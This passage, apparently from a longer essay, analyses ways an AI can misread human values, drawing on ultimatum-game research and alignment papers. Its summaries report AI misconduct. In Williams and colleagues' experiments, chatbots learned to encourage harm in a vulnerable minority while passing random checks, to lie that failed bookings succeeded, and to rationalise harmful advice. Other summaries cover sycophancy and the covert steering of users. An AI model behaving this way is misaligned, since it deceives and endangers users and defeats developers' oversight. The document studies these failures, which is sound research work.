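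Mistaking a bargaining stance for a goal can prevent a deal that both sides want. Suppose the user would take $3,500 but says she wants $5,000, and her partner would pay $4,500 but says he won't go above $2,000. If each has an AI that treats the stated figure as final, they will reach no agreement and legal fees will use up the money. She loses at least $3,500 and he loses at least $5,500. Fehr and Fischbacher's responders raised their minimum from about 3 units out of 10 to more than 4 when later proposers could see their record. An AI that had watched only the games with visible records would therefore reject an offer of 3.5 units even when no later proposer could see the choice, on behalf of someone who would have accepted it. This mistake is fairly easy to catch if the AI reports each offer before rejecting it.

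Confusing spite with fairness mostly harms other people. Of the people in Brañas-Garza and colleagues' study who refused every unequal offer, more than four times as many gave half in the dictator game as gave nothing. An AI that took every refusal as fairness might still recommend someone who gives nothing to divide a team's bonus. If it took every refusal as spite, it would dismiss the complaints of the much larger group who share equally.

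An AI that imitates people could also pick up spite from them. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* distinguishes wanting to harm others for its own sake from punishing norm-breakers as a means to some other end. A spiteful AI would be more willing to enter a conflict that harms it instead of settling peacefully. Since a rejection can come from spite or from a wish to punish a broken norm, rejections alone are a poor way to teach an AI when to punish.

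### Treating everyone as selfish

The economist George Stigler, quoted in Stucke (2009), thought that people usually follow their self-interest when it conflicts with the ethical values they profess. An AI built on that view would underestimate how often people reject low offers, and it might not discover the error.

One reason is that people may give self-interested explanations for choices they made on other grounds. Miller (2001), in *The norm of self-interest*, argues that Western cultures have a norm that self-interest is, and ought to be, a powerful cause of behaviour, and that this norm leads people to act and speak as if they cared more about their material interests than they do. For example, a user who refuses $2,000 because she thinks the split is wrong might tell her assistant that the sum isn't worth the paperwork.

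Assuming that people are self-interested can also change what they do. Buchter argues in *Promoting social norms* that economics textbooks and teaching can make this assumption self-fulfilling by promoting self-interest as a norm. Alkire and Deneulin warn that policies designed for self-interested people may displace people's other motives. An AI that set pay or wrote workplace rules on the same assumption could affect many people this way at once.

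An AI can put people in situations where they look selfish even though their motives haven't changed. In an experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rullière, most responders became willing to accept zero when several of them competed for one offer. Fehr and Schmidt's theory explains this without assuming they were selfish. If an AI believed people cared only about money, and so arranged every negotiation as this kind of competition, it would see the behavior it expected.

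### Pursuing only part of what people want

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when an AI pursues, as far as it can, a partly correct account of what people value.

In their example, the designers of a system that recommends posts care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can total at most 100. The designers tell the AI about only the first two, which are easier to measure. The table uses an invented starting point and assumes that none of the four can fall below zero.

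| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The AI improves things at first, since revenue and quality were low. But it doesn't stop at the best point, because it can always get a little more of what it counts by giving up something it doesn't count. Designers who checked on it partway would find it working well.

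Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles down, everything the designers left out ends at its lowest possible level. They also show when the loss can be arbitrarily large: the neglected things must be able to get bad enough, and there must be a limit to how far gains elsewhere can make up for them. For the user with the $2,000 offer, an AI that negotiated only for money would give up an apology to get one more dollar. Their proposed remedies include letting people revise the AI's goal as circumstances change and limiting how much the AI changes the world.

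These results cover goals that leave something out entirely. The philosopher Sven Neth objected in 2026 that a simplified goal might instead take everything into account, but crudely. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) find that catastrophe is still possible in that case. They imagine an AI that controls two railway switches with four possible settings between them. Its values match people's for three of the settings. In the fourth, the trains collide, and people assign it a value of 0 while the AI assigns it 1. An AI that only rated settings would be right about three of the four, but one that chose the setting it valued most would cause a crash. Cross and colleagues show that such goals can pass a test of accuracy, but they don't show that training is likely to produce them.

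The danger of misreading values also grows with the AI's ability. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare a humanoid robot that acts at random with one that pursues an arbitrary goal brilliantly. The random robot falls over, while the brilliant one may rearrange the world to suit its goal. They prove that, under their conditions, an AI that judges its actions only by outcomes and never revises its goal becomes catastrophic once it is capable enough. Limiting its abilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable. A misreading that does little harm in an assistant that drafts emails could therefore do a lot of harm in one that runs a company.

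### Taking engagement for satisfaction

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues modelled a platform whose operators want to make its users better off but can see only usage. The users have inconsistent preferences, so they sometimes keep scrolling when they would rather have stopped.

Suppose a woman reads ten posts a day. Each takes a minute and is worth 1.2 minutes of her time, so she comes out 2 minutes ahead. The platform then makes the posts more gripping. She reads 30, each worth 1.05 minutes, and comes out 1.5 minutes ahead. After another change, she reads 60, six times as many as at first, but each is worth only 0.95 minutes, so she ends up 3 minutes behind.

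The platform sees only success until she deletes the app. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, too, changes can raise engagement steadily until users abruptly quit. Other changes in the same model raise both engagement and well-being. The kind of change depends on the content, and a platform can't tell which kind it has made by counting the minutes users spend.

### Learning to win approval

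Ratings seem a better guide than time spent, because a user who clicks a thumbs-up has at least said she is pleased. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to earn good ratings from users simulated by other language models.

Some of these users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and gave better ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training. Other users asked for help with a booking, not knowing it had failed. The chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through, because users disliked hearing about the error.

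In the first setting, Williams and colleagues then had only 2 per cent of users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from information about their character and gave them the harmful encouragement, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. Someone who checked a random sample of conversations would probably have thought the chatbot was safe. Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them, often showed little or no change.

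Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. After Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying but began to talk users out of their trips, for example by mentioning bad weather. When the researchers let a trained chatbot reason in writing before it answered, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's good. That reasoning may not show how the chatbot arrived at the advice, but it could easily have reassured a developer who read it.

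These experiments used simulated users, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the ratings were unrealistic. The experiments show that training on approval can teach a model to exploit a small minority of users, but they don't measure how often commercial chatbots do this.

Training on approval may also cause less ordinary flattery than researchers have assumed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Before the models were trained on people's preferences between answers, they already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy score they had afterwards. The preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the flattery came from earlier stages, including training to imitate example answers that developers had chosen.

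The two findings are compatible. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that preference training increases sycophancy when flattering answers are over-represented among the highest-scoring answers. Williams and colleagues built their simulated users so that harmful agreement would score well, while the preference data for the open models may have rewarded it much less.

*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for designing models around users' well-being, discusses reports of people who developed delusions while talking to a chatbot. They told it they were frightened or unsure about what was happening, and the chatbot kept affirming their interpretation when it could have suggested an ordinary explanation. These reports show that the harm can be severe, but not how common it is.

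*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed the flattery, stopped conversing with the AI and used it only for practical tasks. But someone who enjoys the agreement has little reason to object, and the developer takes her good ratings as a sign that nothing is wrong.

### Reading one group's wishes as everyone's

The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained could identify which users to exploit. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model can't detect what each user wants. They trained a model to please simulated users and varied, from none to half, the share who privately hoped to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were at fault in a quarrel. Other Reddit users had judged half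 of these people to be at fault.

Before training, the model cleared 34 per cent of the people at fault. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in the training group raised that figure by 3 to 4 points. Asking the model to say directly if they were wrong gave people little protection. The figure rose by 11 points for those who asked and by 13 for those who made no request. The model became more lenient with everyone, but it could still tell the two groups of posters apart as well as before.

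When users stated their goals during training, the model learned to tell those who wanted validation that they weren't at fault. It did so at least 96 per cent of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and was harder on the other users than before. When the goals were hidden, the model had also flattered users who didn't want it. These users were simulated too, and most of the results come from one small model.

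An AI could generalise norms of fairness in the same way. Suppose it had learned from the Kenyan farmers who often rejected offers of 30 per cent, and was screening offers for a villager on Yasawa, where most people accepted even zero. It would turn down money she would have taken, and if it never told her about the offers, it would never see her accept one. The same problem arises within a country, since GPT-5.4 could usually predict what most Americans would prefer but not which of them would disagree.

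An AI can also misread people's values from what they accept. The philosopher Iason Gabriel warns in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that people adapt their preferences to their circumstances, so their choices may reflect discrimination rather than what they want or deserve. If a group of workers has learned to expect and accept a fifth of what others earn, an AI may conclude that a fifth is enough and keep offering it.

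### Should an AI serve hostile wishes?

Suppose an AI correctly infers that a user wants her former partner to suffer. The economist John Harsanyi argued that a calculation of what is best for society should leave out preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. In a passage Russell quotes, Harsanyi says that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another.

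Russell uses the term negative altruism for preferences of this kind, in which a person is happier purely because someone else is worse off. He thinks they are more common than one might expect and come more from envy and pride than from cruelty. He retells the economist Jeffrey Sachs's story of a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his animals and a child in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children. Russell thinks designers can reasonably discount such preferences if they do so cautiously.

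To discount envy, an AI first has to find it. Russell's account of caring and envy can be written as a formula for one person's utility:

U = own well-being + C × other's well-being − E × (other's well-being − own well-being)

where C is how much she cares about the other person and E is how much she envies him when he is ahead, or enjoys being ahead herself. Collecting the terms gives

U = (1 + E) × own well-being + (C − E) × other's well-being

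One woman has a C of 0.8 and an E of 0.5, so her utility is 1.5 times her own well-being plus 0.3 times the other person's. Another has a C of 0.2 and no envy, so her utility is her own well-being plus 0.2 times the other person's. The second formula is the first divided by 1.5, and dividing a utility formula by a positive number doesn't change anyone's choices, so the two women will always behave alike. But if an AI leaves out envy, it will treat the first woman as caring four times as much about other people as the second does.

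Russell concedes that it may be hard to tell a caring but envious person from one who cares little. He adds that pride and envy might be essential to self-respect, so ignoring them could have unwelcome effects. In slides for a talk earlier the same year, Russell (2019) had simply proposed to "zero out" sadism, pride and envy. The difficulty of telling the two people apart is awkward for his wider proposal, because *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* treats human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about what people prefer.

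In the ultimatum game, a responder's refusal of $2 doesn't reveal her motive, but the weight it gets under Harsanyi's rule can depend on that motive. If she refuses because she hates having less than the proposer, that might count as envy under the rule. If she wants to get back at the proposer, that might count as resentment. Excluding either motive leaves only her wish for money, so an AI following the rule should take the $2 for her. But if she refuses because she thinks it wrong to go along with such a split, her refusal deserves full weight.

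The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues that social evaluation should ignore people's concern for others, whether kind or malicious, where it doesn't affect their own welfare. An AI following this rule wouldn't have to separate kindness from malice, but it would still need to know how the concern affected the person who felt it. It would also ignore the motive of a responder who refuses on principle and isn't made to feel worse by the proposer's $8. Sen called this kind of motive commitment.

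Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects to a related part of Harsanyi's theory, which sets aside choices people make rashly or in strong excitement. Heath thinks this exclusion makes the theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom. Excluding hostile preferences raises the same worry, because whoever decides which feelings count gains power over everyone who has them.

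A personal assistant can avoid much of this dispute by judging what the user asks for, not why she asks. It can refuse to send false accusations to her partner's clients whether she is malicious or sincerely believes he deserves it. It can turn down the $2,000 on her instructions even if she is envious, because she is entitled to refuse the money. The problem returns when an AI has to divide something among many people, because it must then decide how much weight to give each person's wishes.

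### Overriding people or indulging them

The table compares the mistakes by the criteria at the start of this section. The entries are judgements, because nobody has measured these harms on a common scale.

| Mistake | Who is likely to lose | Can they notice? | Can anyone undo it? | Does it seem to confirm itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle read as irrationality | The user | Not if the AI hides the steering | Often | Yes, if she gives in |
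| Passing anger read as a lasting value | The user and her target | Yes, but often too late | Often not | Yes, if the target retaliates |
| Bargaining stance read as a goal | Both sides of the deal | Yes, if they see the offers | Until the offer expires | Sometimes |
| Spite read as fairness | People in the user's power | Often | Usually | Sometimes |
| Fairness read as spite | People with a fair complaint | Often | Usually | Rarely |
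| Everyone read as selfish | Large numbers of people | Rarely | Slowly | Yes |
| One group's norms read as everyone's | People outside the group | Only if they see the alternatives | Usually | Yes, if the AI screens their options |
| Approval read as benefit | Many users, a few of them severely | Rarely, since agreement is pleasant | Sometimes not | Yes, because ratings rise |

People who most fear an AI that overrides its users can point out that good intentions easily go wrong. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) observes that a true altruist could run an AI for the benefit of society, but would become a dictator as soon as society's preferences differed from the altruist's idea of them. Users are the people best placed to correct a mistaken AI, but they can do so only if it defers to them.

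Those who worry more about indulgence can answer that deferring to users doesn't help if the AI has learned to shape what they want. They also have more experimental evidence, because two teams have trained models that learned to exploit or flatter simulated users, while the case against overriding people rests mainly on argument. This difference in evidence doesn't mean that overriding is less likely or less harmful. The experiments tested what happens when an AI seeks approval, and an AI would often lose approval by overriding people.

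The two dangers can also occur together. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained encouraged users' worst impulses while reasoning that this was good for the users, and the booking chatbot tried to please people by steering them away from what they had asked for. In both cases, the users could not know what the AI was doing.

How well people can detect and correct a mistake therefore seems a better guide to its danger than whether the AI was too forceful or too compliant. By this measure, mistaking approval for benefit is the most dangerous, followed by assuming everyone is selfish, since both can affect many people and produce misleading evidence of success. Acting on passing anger also ranks near the top because a single case can do permanent damage. Someone who cares more about personal freedom than welfare could reasonably rank secretly steering people first, even when it leaves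 them better off.
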